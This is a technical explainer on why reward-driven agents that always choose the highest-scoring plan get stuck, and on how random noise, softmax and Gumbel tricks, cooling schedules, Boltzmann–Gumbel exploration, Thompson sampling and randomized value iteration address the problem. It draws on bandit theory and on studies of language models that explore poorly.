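# Random noise and novelty bonuses in reward-based plan selection

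## How a reward-driven agent picks a plan and gets stuck

A reward-driven agent that always picks the plan it rates highest can settle on a mediocre one and never collect the evidence that a better one exists. Random noise and novelty bonuses are two ways of getting the agent to try plans it does not currently rate highest. Both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring.

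A plan is an action or sequence of actions that an agent can consider, score and carry out, such as pressing a button or following a route across a city. The plan score is the agent's current estimate of the reward the plan will bring, and it may be wrong. The agent repeatedly proposes some plans, scores them, carries out the one with the highest score, observes the reward, and corrects that plan's score. Always choosing the plan with the highest score is called greedy choice.

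The simplest correction is a running average, so that a plan's score is the mean of the rewards it has paid so far. A common alternative moves the score a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, use this version, which comes from psychology:

new score = old score + learning rate × (reward − old score)

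The learning rate lies between 0 and 1. With a rate of 0.2, a plan with a score of 0.5 that earns a reward of 1 rises to 0.6. Under both rules, a plan the agent does not carry out keeps its old score, however wrong, and this is the main reason the agent gets stuck.

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, write this probability as π(a | s) for action a in situation s. A greedy agent's policy puts all the probability on one action, whereas softmax choice spreads it over several according to their scores.

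### Bandit problems and regret

Researchers usually study the fault in the bandit problem, which takes its name from a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes an agent that picks one option from a fixed set in each of a number of rounds and receives a random reward. The odds depend on the option and never change. The agent does not know the odds, and it sees only the reward of the option it picked. Similarly, a news website choosing a headline for each visitor sees whether the visitor clicked but learns nothing about the headlines it did not show.

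Every pick earns a reward and yields information. Exploitation means taking the option that looks best on the information so far, while exploration means taking an option to learn about it. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with always taking the truly best option. If the best option pays 0.6 on average and the agent spends 100 rounds on one that pays 0.5, its regret is 10. How regret grows matters more than its size at any one moment. It grows ever more slowly when an agent is homing in on the best option, but keeps growing at a constant rate when the agent is stuck on a worse one.

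### Two plans

Suppose plan A always gives a reward of 0.5. Plan B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 0.6, which is 0.1 higher than plan A's. The agent starts with no information about these rewards. It tries each plan once, then greedily chooses whichever has the higher average reward so far.

Four times in ten, B gives no reward on that first try. The scores are then 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so the agent chooses A. A always gives 0.5, so its score doesn't change, and B's score stays at 0 because the agent isn't trying B. The agent therefore chooses A every time from then on. On average, it gets 0.1 less per choice than it would from B, or 100 less over a thousand choices. The agent can't tell this from its records, since its score for A is exactly right. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, present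 a nearly identical case as the classic example of greedy failure.

The agent can still get stuck on the worse plan after a successful first try of B. If B gives a reward of 1 at first, the agent keeps taking B, but drops it if failures ever outnumber successes and the average reward falls below 0.5. If B succeeds six times in ten and the agent breaks ties at random, the probability that it ever drops B, counting from the first try, is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Failure on the first try contributes 0.4 to this probability. The remaining 0.27 or so comes from cases where the agent drops B later, after ten further tries of B on average.

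A fixed learning rate makes this problem worse. At a rate of 0.1, seven failures in a row lower even a perfect score of 1 for B to 0.48, which is below A's score of 0.5. Such a run will eventually happen, and the agent will then stop choosing B permanently.

*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) splits a greedy agent's regret into a part that accumulates while the agent is still sampling and a part that grows with the number of choices. With two plans, the second part is the number of choices times the gap between the plans times the probability of settling on the worse one. Here that is 1,000 × 0.1 × 2/3, or about 67.

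The agent's lasting errors are all underestimates. If it scores a plan too high, it carries out the plan, sees the rewards and lowers the score, but if it scores a plan too low, it avoids the plan and the error remains. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect and offer it as another explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk and resistant to change. The two-plan agent also seems averse to risk, because it usually ends up with the sure 0.5, even though it only compares averages and has no built-in preference for certainty. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the theory to learners that try a low-scoring option less often instead of dropping it.

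Slivkins and colleagues use the notion of a decoy to explain when greedy choice falls into this trap and when it doesn't. A decoy is a possible world, consistent with what the agent knows in advance, in which the worse plan gives the same rewards as in the real world but is the best plan available. In the example, a world where A gives a reward of 0.5 and B averages only 0.3 is a decoy. An agent that takes only A sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it can't learn which one it is in no matter how often it takes A.

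If a decoy exists, a greedy agent that has tried each plan once will provably, with some positive probability, stay on the worse plan forever. If none exists, greedy choice does well. For example, there is no decoy if the agent knows beforehand that the two plans' average rewards add up to 1.1, because it can infer from A's reward of 0.5 that B's is 0.6. Few problems rule out decoys like this, and greedy choice fails on almost all instances of several standard families. However, the probability guaranteed by the theorem may be tiny, so we can't conclude from it how often agents get stuck in practice.

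Lock-in also matters less when the agent has fewer choices left. With ten left in the example, it lowers the expected total reward by at most 1. Finding out which plan is better could lose more than that. B's reward is either 0 or 1, so it takes roughly a hundred tries to reliably tell an average of 0.6 from one of 0.5, and if B had been the worse plan, each try would have lost some reward on average. Zhou and colleagues build on this point with a modified greedy rule that credits every plan with some imaginary successes at the start, so that one bad result does not rule it out. In their simulations over fixed horizons, the rule matched or beat leading exploration methods. Greedy choice with a small correction can therefore be sensible for an agent with few choices left.

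### Language models on the same problem

Language models, at least those from 2025 and earlier, often get stuck in the same way when they act as agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had models delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers that answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. In most of the 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-5 chose the better peer either almost every time or almost never. They settled on one peer within the first few rounds, and it was often the worse one.

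At those odds, committing to the wrong peer loses only about five correct answers in 50. The small Qwen model did worse, often staying with a peer that was right 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time. Greedy choice would also produce this behavior if an untried peer counts as scoring zero.

The neglect is easier to see with more options. Schmied and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models 20 options and 50 steps, and even the largest models tried only 45% of the options. Wang and colleagues offered DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 two options that each gave a reward 25% of the time. With the least random output settings, the models chose one option at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of runs. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, mostly didn't change this rigid strategy. Gemini-2.5 did switch more at the highest setting, but when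 one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, its share of good choices fell from 98% to 65%.

Training on bandit problems raises a model's average reward but doesn't stop it from getting stuck. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen 2.5 models this way, and the models matched standard exploration methods on average. But they were more likely than the untrained models to stop exploring early and fail badly. The reinforcement-learning episodes lasted 50 rounds, and a greedy strategy often works well over so few rounds.

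### Three places where the loop occurs

The simplest case is an agent with learned action values. It keeps a number for each action in each situation, in a table or a neural network, and takes the action with the largest number. The two-plan agent does this with a table of two entries. In longer tasks, each number estimates the total reward that will follow the action, including reward many steps later.

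A planner with a model of the world can score plans it has never tried. It generates candidate sequences of actions, uses the model to predict the total reward of each, and carries out the sequence with the highest total. Tree search is one way to organise this. For example, a delivery robot can score a route along a street it has never driven, provided the street is on its map. But the robot can get stuck if the map wrongly shows a short cut as closed. Every route through the short cut then scores badly, so the robot never drives there and never corrects the map.

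Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the human brain also runs a version of the loop. In his account, the cortex produces a thought, which may be a plan such as opening the window. Learned circuits predict what the thought would lead to, and older, largely innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine those predictions with signals such as pain and hunger to produce a score he calls valence. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and may lead to action. If it is negative, the brain discards the thought and searches for another, partly at random. Over time, learning also makes the brain less likely to produce thoughts that scored low.

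Byrnes compares this to how a bacterium swims. It goes straight while conditions improve and turns in random directions more often when they get worse. He suspects that the brain's mechanism evolved from something similar. He presents all this as his own view, not as the consensus of neuroscience.

Byrnes's account also differs from the textbook loop in that the brain never compares every plan at once and picks the best. He allows that some options compete side by side, but says whole thoughts come one after another because each occupies much of the cortex. A person might think of the gym, then the café, then perhaps the gym again. A mediocre plan can win because nothing better came to mind. Valence attaches to thoughts rather than actions, so "I will keep my resolution" and "I will go to that cold, noisy gym" can have opposite valences even though they describe the same trip.

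### Proposing, scoring and carrying out

Randomness can enter the loop at three points. It can change which plans the agent proposes, as the bacterium's random turn does. It can change the scores, if the agent adds a random number (score noise) to each one before picking the highest. Or it can change what the agent carries out, as when an agent scores its plans without noise but, one time in twenty, does something other than the highest-scoring plan.

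Score noise works only on plans that the agent has already proposed. In the two-plan example, adding a random number to B's score of 0 will occasionally raise it above A's 0.5, and the agent will try B again. If the agent had never thought of B, B would have no score to add noise to. A novelty bonus, which raises a plan's score because the plan is new or rarely tried, has the same limit when the agent applies it to a fixed list of plans.

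*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the hard part is proposing points to try. A model has to find the highest value of a hidden curve between 0 and 10, and can query one point at a time. The curve has many moderate hills and a single tall, narrow peak. The answers are exact, so no scores mislead the model. Yet models often found a hill and spent most of their remaining queries around it. A few lines of code did better by spreading 80% of the queries at random over the whole range, then searching near the best point. With 36 queries, the code reached 94% of the maximum, compared with 85% for GPT-5 and 30% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

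An agent can also go wrong between scoring a plan and acting on the score. Schmied and colleagues found that 87% of their models' written reasoning was correct, but 64% of the actions that followed correct reasoning were still greedy. Choi and colleagues traced a failure to the scoring itself. Given one peer that was right 60% of the time and another that was right 40% of the time, their Qwen model finished on the worse peer in half the runs. When a separate program computed the scores, including a bonus for little-tried peers, the model read them correctly and never finished on the worse peer.

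An agent can explore in imagination or in the world. To explore in imagination, it runs unlikely plans through its model to predict their results. This takes only computing time and may turn up a good plan that the agent had overlooked, but it cannot supply facts that the model lacks. If everything the agent knows about B comes from one try that earned no reward, every imagined try of B will also earn none. To correct B's score, the agent has to carry B out and see what reward it gets, but with some plans a single real try can do harm that cannot be undone.

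## Adding random noise to plan scores

With score noise, an agent draws a new random number for each plan before every choice, adds it to that plan's score, and carries out the plan with the highest total. It then discards the random numbers without adding them to the stored scores. If plan A scores 0.5 and plan B scores 0, draws of −0.05 for A and 0.6 for B give totals of 0.45 and 0.6, so the agent carries out B.

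*On the Optimality of Perturbations in Stochastic and Adversarial Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Kim and Tewari, 2019) traces the idea of adding random noise to scores to work by James Hannan in 1957. Theorists call this family of methods "follow the perturbed leader", where the leader is the option with the best record so far.

The random numbers can come from any distribution, but the Gumbel distribution is the most convenient because it gives an exact formula for the chance of each choice. A Gumbel draw with noise scale b falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x/b)). To produce a draw, the agent can take a random number U between 0 and 1, compute −ln(−ln U) (Graduate Descent's blog post *Gumbel-Max Trick*), and multiply the result by b. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) gives the average draw as about 0.58b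 and the variance as π²b²/6, so the standard deviation is about 1.28b. The average does not affect the choice because it is the same for every plan. Large positive draws are more common than large negative ones. At a scale of 0.1, one draw in a hundred is above 0.46 and one in a hundred is below −0.15.

### Why Gumbel noise gives softmax choice

Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration, picks plan i, with score sᵢ, with probability

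P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / [exp(s₁/T) + exp(s₂/T) + … ]

where the sum runs over all plans and T is the temperature. Near zero temperature this is greedy choice, and at a very high temperature all plans become equally likely. Taking the highest score after adding Gumbel noise of scale b gives exactly these probabilities, with T equal to b.

The proof is short and follows *The Gumbel-Max Trick for Discrete Distributions* (Adams, 2013). We can divide every noisy score by b without changing which one is highest. Let wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/b), and let W be the sum of all the w's.

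1. By the Gumbel formula, plan j's noisy score is below z with probability exp(−wⱼe^(−z)).
2. The derivative of this expression for plan i gives the probability density of its noisy score at z, which is wᵢe^(−z) exp(−wᵢe^(−z)).
3. Plan i wins with a noisy score of z if every other plan is below z. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the exponents add up to give wᵢe^(−z) exp(−We^(−z)).
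4. This is the derivative of (wᵢ/W) exp(−We^(−z)), which rises from 0 to wᵢ/W as z runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. The total probability that plan i wins is therefore wᵢ/W, which is the softmax formula.

Huijben and colleagues explain the same result with a race. Suppose students arrive at a poster at random, averaging 8 an hour, and professors do the same, averaging 2 an hour. The first person to arrive is a student with probability 8/10. Adding Gumbel noise to the plan scores is equivalent to having each plan i arrive at random at rate wᵢ, where the plan with the highest noisy score is the first to arrive. Cohen Indelman and Hazan (2024), in *On The Statistical Representation Properties Of The Perturb-Softmax And The Perturb-Argmax*, credit the equivalence to Emil Gumbel (1954) and Duncan Luce (1959).

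It follows that the odds between any two plans depend only on the gap between their scores and the noise scale, whatever other plans are available. With two plans, the agent picks the lower-scoring one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(gap/b))

Only the ratio of the gap between plan scores to the noise scale matters, so a scale of 0.1 adds substantial noise when rewards range from 0 to 1 and almost none when they range from 0 to 100. A language model's temperature setting applies the same formula to the model's scores for possible next words.

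### Epsilon-greedy choice

Epsilon-greedy choice also explores at random, but its random picks don't depend on the scores. The agent picks a plan uniformly at random with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the highest-scoring one. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the resulting probabilities for K plans as 1 − ε + ε/K for the highest-scoring plan and ε/K for each of the others. Softmax choice is also widely used, though less than epsilon-greedy, according to *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025).

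Suppose three plans score 0.5, 0.45 and −1. With ε at 0.1, an epsilon-greedy agent picks each of the two lower-scoring plans 3.3% of the time. An agent that adds Gumbel noise of scale 0.1 picks the 0.45 plan 38% of the time and the −1 plan about once in five million choices. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* recommends softmax choice because the agent then concentrates on finding out which of the promising actions is best. *Count Counts* (2025) treats softmax as a generalised form of epsilon-greedy in which the amount of exploration depends on the scores, and argues that it is typically more efficient.

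That argument assumes the scores are roughly right. If the plan scored −1 is actually excellent and the agent just had bad luck with it, softmax will almost never retry it and correct the score, while epsilon-greedy will retry it about once in 30 choices.

Plans A and B show the same weakness in softmax choice, which explores most between plans with close scores. Here the agent most needs to explore B, whose score is far too low because an unlucky first try left it at 0. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 retries B in 5% of its choices, and once the scores are correct, it chooses A 5% of the time. With Gumbel noise, the agent would need a scale of about 0.17 to retry B equally often, and it would then choose A 36% of the time once the scores were correct.

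### Gaussian and uniform noise

Gaussian noise, the bell curve, gives different choice probabilities from softmax. It produces extreme values less often than Gumbel noise, so a plan that needs a large draw to win is chosen less often. Gumbel noise of scale 0.05 lifts B's score of 0 above A's 0.5 about once in 22,000 choices, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation does so about once in 57 million. The difference is small at five times that scale, where B wins about one choice in eight under Gumbel noise and one in seven under Gaussian noise.

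If noise is drawn uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2, it can close a gap of at most 0.4, so an agent that scores A at 0.5 and B at 0 will never retry B. Kim and Tewari give an example in which the noise also narrows as an option is tried more often. Two options have true average rewards of 1 and 0. After ten choices, the agent has tried the better option once, for a reward of −1, and the worse one nine times, for an average of 1/3. The better option's noisy score now lies between −2 and 0 and the worse one's between 0 and 2/3, so the agent never returns to the better option. Kim and Tewari fix this by widening the noise range by a factor that grows slowly with the total number of choices.

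### What a fixed noise scale costs

The formula gives both the chance of discovering that B is better and the loss from continuing to explore afterwards. The table's middle columns show the first as the chance of retrying B after a failed first try (when A scores 0.5 and B scores 0), and the second as A's share of choices once the scores are correct (0.5 for A and 0.6 for B).

| Noise scale | Chance of retrying B at each choice | A's share once scores are correct | Reward then lost per 1,000 choices |
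|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 22,000 | 12% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 150 | 27% | 27 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 8 | 40% | 40 |

With noise at a scale of 0.05, an agent with a thousand choices has only about a 4% chance of retrying B. At 0.1, it waits 150 choices on average before retrying B and loses about 15 in reward by waiting. One retry is also not enough to show which plan is better. If B succeeds, its average rises to 0.5, level with A's, and the agent takes each plan half the time until it learns more. If B fails again, its average stays at 0 and the wait starts over.

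At a noise scale of 0.25, the agent rediscovers B quickly but still takes the worse plan in 40% of its choices, even after a million tries have made both scores almost exact. It loses 40 per thousand, which is less than the 67 per thousand that greedy choice loses on average in the long run. But by then the agent learns nothing more from the noise, so the loss has no benefit. Lowering the scale reduces this loss but makes the agent take longer to rediscover B, and no fixed scale avoids both problems.

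### Reducing the noise over time

The obvious remedy is to start with a lot of noise and reduce it as the scores improve. Huijben and colleagues describe this gradual lowering of the temperature, or cooling, as a common approach. A natural schedule sets the noise scale at the t-th choice to

b(t) = 1/(c ln t)

where the constant c controls how fast the agent cools. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) analyses nearly the same schedule for agents that learn action values.

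Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, proved that such schedules can go wrong in two ways. The first, covered by their Proposition 1, is cooling too slowly. The proposition assumes that two options already have exactly correct scores, which differ by Δ, so any further exploration is wasted. Regret can grow only logarithmically with the number of choices, the best any method can achieve in general, if the chance of taking the worse option falls roughly as 1/t. This requires 1/b(t) to grow at least as fast as ln(tΔ²)/Δ. If it grows more slowly by a factor of 1 + α, regret over n choices rises at least as fast as n^(α/(1+α)), for a given gap. Cooling at half the required rate (α = 1) therefore makes regret grow at least as fast as the square root of n.

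The gap between plans A and B is 0.1, so c has to be about 10. If c is 2, the agent still chooses A, the worse plan, 20% of the time around its thousandth choice and 6% of the time around its millionth, even with perfect scores.

Theorem 1 shows that if cooling is too fast, with 1/b(t) above 2 ln t from the start, there is a problem on which regret grows in proportion to the number of choices made, as it does under greedy choice. The proof uses a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.5 + Δ and nothing otherwise. When Δ is 0.1, these are plans A and B.

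If bad luck leaves B's score at 0, the gap in scores is 0.5, and the chance of retrying B at choice t is slightly below t^(−c/2). At c = 2, this chance is about 1/t, and since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, the agent will eventually retry B. If c is above 2, the chances add up to a finite total, so there is a positive probability that the agent never tries B again.

At c = 4, for example, an agent that tries each plan once and then follows the schedule has a 1 in 10 chance of retrying B at the third choice, 1 in 17 at the fourth and 1 in 10,001 at the hundredth. Multiplying the chances of not retrying gives a 68% chance that it never goes back to B. Since B fails on its first try 40% of the time, at least 27% of such agents lock in to the worse plan in this way alone. At c = 10, the value that would stop the waste, an agent whose first try of B fails has a more than 99% chance of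 never retrying it.

So on this problem, c must be at least about 10 to avoid wasting choices, but at most 2 to be sure of recovering from bad luck. A smaller gap Δ makes the conflict worse, because stopping the waste then requires faster cooling.

### A schedule that needs to know the answer

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a schedule that works. It keeps the temperature at 1 for a long opening period, in which the agent chooses almost at random, and then drops it abruptly to Δ/ln(tΔ²), the level required by Proposition 1. By then all the scores are very probably close to correct, so lowering the temperature quickly is safe. They acknowledge that the schedule is artificial and compare it to exploring for a while and then committing to the best option.

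The problem is the length of the opening, which is 16eK ln(n)/Δ² choices, where K is the number of options, n is the total number of choices, and Δ is the gap between the best two options. The agent needs to know n and Δ in advance, but knowing Δ would already tell it much of what it is trying to learn. For plans A and B and a million choices, the opening lasts about 120,000 choices, after which the temperature falls from 1 to 0.014. With only a thousand choices, the formula gives an opening of 60,000, so the agent never reaches the end of it. These constants come from a proof and are surely larger than necessary, but the length of the opening does depend on the gap.

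They call this schedule non-monotone and conclude that every monotone schedule is suboptimal. But the temperature in their schedule never rises, which makes it monotone too, so their conclusion is better read as applying to schedules set without knowing the gap and the number of choices.

Another fix is to guarantee every option a minimum chance of being chosen. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues discuss an earlier schedule by Satinder Singh and co-workers that adjusts the temperature so that each option has a probability of at least 1/t at choice t. This prevents permanent lock-in, but it works slowly. Over a million choices, it guarantees each option only about 14 expected tries, while telling B's 0.6 from A's 0.5 takes roughly a hundred. Regret then grows more slowly than the number of choices, but on some problems only slightly. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) instead mixes a little pure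 exploration into softmax choice. The amount can be arbitrarily small, but the regret bounds fail without it. Both fixes make softmax choice more like epsilon-greedy choice, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues conclude that standard softmax choice is no more effective than epsilon-greedy at limiting regret.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues simulated a million softmax choices among ten options, nine of which paid 1 with 50% probability and the tenth with 51%. They tried a constant temperature, one that fell with the logarithm of the number of choices made, and one that fell with the square root of that number. Some of these schedules did reasonably well with lucky settings. When the researchers replaced the best option's first 5,000 rewards with zeros, all three failed to identify it, while two methods that take the number of tries into account still performed well. The test is weak evidence of how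 often cooled softmax fails in practice, because a run of 5,000 failures would essentially never happen by chance at those odds. But it does show that the schedules have no means of recovering from such a run.

### When cooling works anyway

Cooled softmax does much better when there are many good options. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, proved that its regret is close to the best possible when the number of options is around the square root of the number of choices the agent makes and enough of the options are nearly optimal. If the agent gives up on one good option by mistake, it still has others. And when the noise makes it pick an option other than the current leader, that option is usually almost as good.

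In their simulations, each option's average reward was a random number between 0 and 1. With 20 options and 50,000 choices, greedy choice had an average regret of 1,056 and cooled softmax 604. Thompson sampling, whose randomness reflects how uncertain each score is, had an average regret of 102. From about 50 options onwards, greedy choice and cooled softmax had practically the same regret, so softmax's noise neither helped nor hurt. By 100 options, both had caught up with Thompson sampling.

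When good options are scarce, as with plans A and B, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues fault the noise for ignoring how uncertain each score is. Suppose plan B has a score of 0 after one failure, and a third plan, C, has a score of 0 after a thousand failures. The agent has good reason to retry B and almost none to retry C, but it retries both equally often because all plans share one noise scale. Cooling doesn't distinguish between them either, because the temperature depends on the total number of choices the agent has made. If the agent has tried B once in a thousand choices and spent the other 999 on A and C, B's score is no more reliable than it was right after that one try. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues propose giving each option its own noise scale, which shrinks as the agent tries that option.

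## Noise that follows uncertainty and lasts for a whole plan

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call their method of separate noise scales Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration. The Gumbel noise on plan i has the scale

bᵢ = C/√Nᵢ

Here Nᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried plan i, and C is a constant. The noise shrinks with the square root of Nᵢ because the typical error of the plan's average reward does too. Four times as many tries halve both. For rewards between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues recommend a C of 1/2.

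Suppose the agent has tried plan A 100 times, with a score of 0.5, and plan B once, with a score of 0. The noise scales are then 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B, and the agent chooses B with a probability of 29%, so on average it retries B within three or four choices. If B fails again, the probability falls to about 20%, and after ten failures to about 4%. Further tries of A don't reduce the probability of choosing B, so the agent can't get stuck on A after one unlucky try of B.

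These figures use the Gumbel formula given earlier, in which the average draw is 0.58 times the noise scale. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues add another 0.58 times the scale to every draw. This addition cancels out when all plans share one scale, but here it raises B's total more than A's, which makes the probability of a retry 44%. With draws that average zero, the probability would be 19%.

The noise also shrinks as the agent gains experience with the plans. Once the agent has tried both plans a thousand times and its scores are correct, it chooses A about once in 560 choices. A fixed noise scale for both plans would have to be 0.57 to give a 29% chance of retrying B, and the agent would then keep choosing A 46% of the time, even with correct scores.

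Regret under Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration grows at most in proportion to K(ln n)²/Δ, where n is the number of choices and all K − 1 worse options trail the best by Δ. Unlike the cooling schedule that works, this method doesn't require the agent to know n or Δ in advance. The bound is somewhat worse than logarithmic growth, which is the best possible. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* later reduced the power of the logarithm from 2 to any chosen number above 1. For plans A and B, the full formula gives a regret of at most about 2,650 over a million choices, compared with an average of about 67,000 for greedy choice. Over a thousand choices, the agent could lose at most 100 anyway, so the formula's higher limit adds no information.

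In the ten-option simulation, only two methods coped with the run of zero rewards. One was Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, and the other adds an upper-confidence bonus, which is larger for options the agent has tried less. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration did slightly better, and it did notably well at the recommended value of C.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, derives the noise from the agent's beliefs. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each plan's average reward. Before each choice, it draws one possible average per plan from these distributions and carries out the plan with the highest draw. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs with the reward. The agent therefore picks each plan with a probability equal to its belief that the plan is the best.

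Suppose the agent knows that A yields 0.5 and starts out believing that B's average is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After one failure, it gives B a 25% chance of averaging more than 0.5, so it retries B in a quarter of its choices, close to the 29% above. After ten straight failures, that chance falls to 1 in 2,048, but Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration still retries B about once in 25 choices. Ten straight failures are strong evidence against B, but the noise scale C/√Nᵢ depends only on the number of tries, not their results.

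Thompson sampling requires the agent to have a starting belief and a way to update it, which is easy for successes and failures but hard for a neural network. It also isn't always the best way to explore. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) note in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* that other methods can learn much faster when the options carry more complex information about each other. For example, Thompson sampling never picks a plan that is certainly not the best, even if trying it once would reveal which plan is best.

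### Why the noise has to last

Noise that follows uncertainty is enough when each choice stands alone. But in a task with many steps, the agent may have to make a series of unusual choices before it learns anything. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a boat in a square grid. Each episode, or full run of the task, begins in the top left corner. At each step the boat moves down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth -1, with equal probability, and its contents never change.

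With 20 rows, the agent has to choose right 20 times in a row to open the chest. If it chooses left or right at random with equal probability at each step, it succeeds in 1 in 2²⁰ episodes, or about one in a million. Each move to the right also carries a penalty of 0.0005, which makes success even less likely for an agent that learns. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 soon learns that moving right brings a penalty and no reward. It then goes right only one time in 20, and the chance of 20 such moves in a row is about 1 in 10²⁶.

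Osband and colleagues call it dithering when an agent adds independent randomness at every step, regardless of what it knows. Deep exploration, by contrast, takes account of what an action may allow the agent to learn many steps later. Rewarding the agent for immediate information isn't enough for deep exploration, because once the agent knows which of its two buttons moves the boat right from the first cell, pressing that button again teaches it nothing new straight away.

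An agent can explore deeply by making one random guess before the episode and sticking to it. Suppose it guesses "treasure" or "bomb" with equal probability. If it guesses treasure, it pursues the treasure in all 20 choices, going right wherever it knows the correct button. If it guessed again at every step, it would have to guess treasure 20 times in a row, and the odds would again be about one in a million.

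The table, from the analysis by Osband and colleagues, shows how many episodes different agents need on average to learn the best policy. The buttons differ from cell to cell, so even an ideal agent needs several episodes to learn the way.

| How the agent explores | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | never learns | never learns |
| Fresh randomness at each step | about a million | about a quadrillion |
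| One random guess held for each episode | at most 40 | at most 100 |
| Always assuming treasure until it has looked | at most 20 | at most 50 |
| Ideal strategy for this problem | 10.5 | 25.5 |

Guessing at random takes up to twice as long as assuming treasure, because half the guesses are "bomb". Osband and colleagues still prefer random guessing because optimism becomes hard to compute in large problems. An optimistic agent has to work out the best outcome its data still allow, while a randomized agent only has to draw one plausible outcome.

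### Randomized least-squares value iteration

Most tasks offer no such simple guess to draw. The method that Osband and colleagues study, randomized least-squares value iteration, draws a complete set of action values instead, which are the agent's estimates of the total reward to follow each action. Zheng Wen introduced the method in 2014. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

1. It takes its stored experience, in which each record contains a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. It adds a separate random number, drawn from a bell curve with variance v, to every stored reward.
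2. It draws a random starting value for each action, so that actions without any records also vary.
3. It fits the action values to the altered data. The first fit covers a single remaining step. The agent then fits values for two remaining steps by adding each altered reward to the best value in the next situation, and continues until it has covered the whole episode.
4. It plays the episode greedily with these values, without adding any more noise.

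Afterwards it stores the new records with their true rewards, discards the random numbers and starts again.

If the agent keeps a separate value for every action in every situation and the starting values have little weight, step 3 sets each action's value to the average, over its records, of the reward plus the noise plus the best value in the next situation. An average of N noise terms has a standard deviation of √v/√N, so the more often the agent has tried an action, the more its noise cancels out. This is the same square-root rule as in Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, although here the agent never calculates a noise scale.

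The method also comes close to Thompson sampling. In linear regression with normally distributed errors, fitting the model to data with the right amount of added noise gives an exact random draw from the Bayesian posterior over the coefficients. With action values the match is only approximate, because each fit uses the highest of several values from the previous fit.

### How the noise produces optimism

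Taking the best value also makes the noise useful. Suppose the agent knows the way to the chest but has never opened it, and its random starting value for opening the chest has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the last cell, it can also turn left and get exactly 0. If the random value is 0.8, opening the chest looks better. The backward fits pass this value up the grid, minus the penalty for each step, so going right looks worth 0.79 from the start. The agent then goes right 20 times and opens the chest.

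If the draw is −0.8, the agent expects 0 from turning left and avoids the chest for this episode. The negative draw isn't passed back to the earlier steps, because the agent would not act on it. The value of reaching the last cell therefore averages about 0.4, even though the draws average 0. This excess appears wherever a route leads to something the agent has few records of, and it shrinks as records accumulate. The same effect can make an agent overestimate plans whose scores contain errors.

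The agent has to use the same random numbers in every backward fit. If it drew new ones for each fit, it would be optimistic about the chest in some and pessimistic in others. The values at the start of the episode would mix the two, and the agent would be less likely to set out for the chest.

### What the regret bounds assume

Osband and colleagues prove that the method's regret over L episodes is at most proportional to H²√(XAL), ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, X is the number of possible situations at each step, and A is the number of actions. They first show that the randomly drawn values are, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best policy. The regret in an episode therefore can't exceed the amount by which the agent overestimates the policy it follows. Following that policy gives the agent data that correct the overestimate, so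 the overestimate shrinks.

Osband and colleagues describe the theorem as a sanity check, and its proof makes strong assumptions. The agent has a separate value for every step, situation and action, so it learns nothing about one situation from another. Rewards are 0 or 1. The regret is an average over randomly generated tasks in which each action's effects are independent of every other action's, so it doesn't rule out much worse results on a particular task. The agent initially values every action at H, the highest possible total reward, so some of its optimism comes from this starting value, not the noise.

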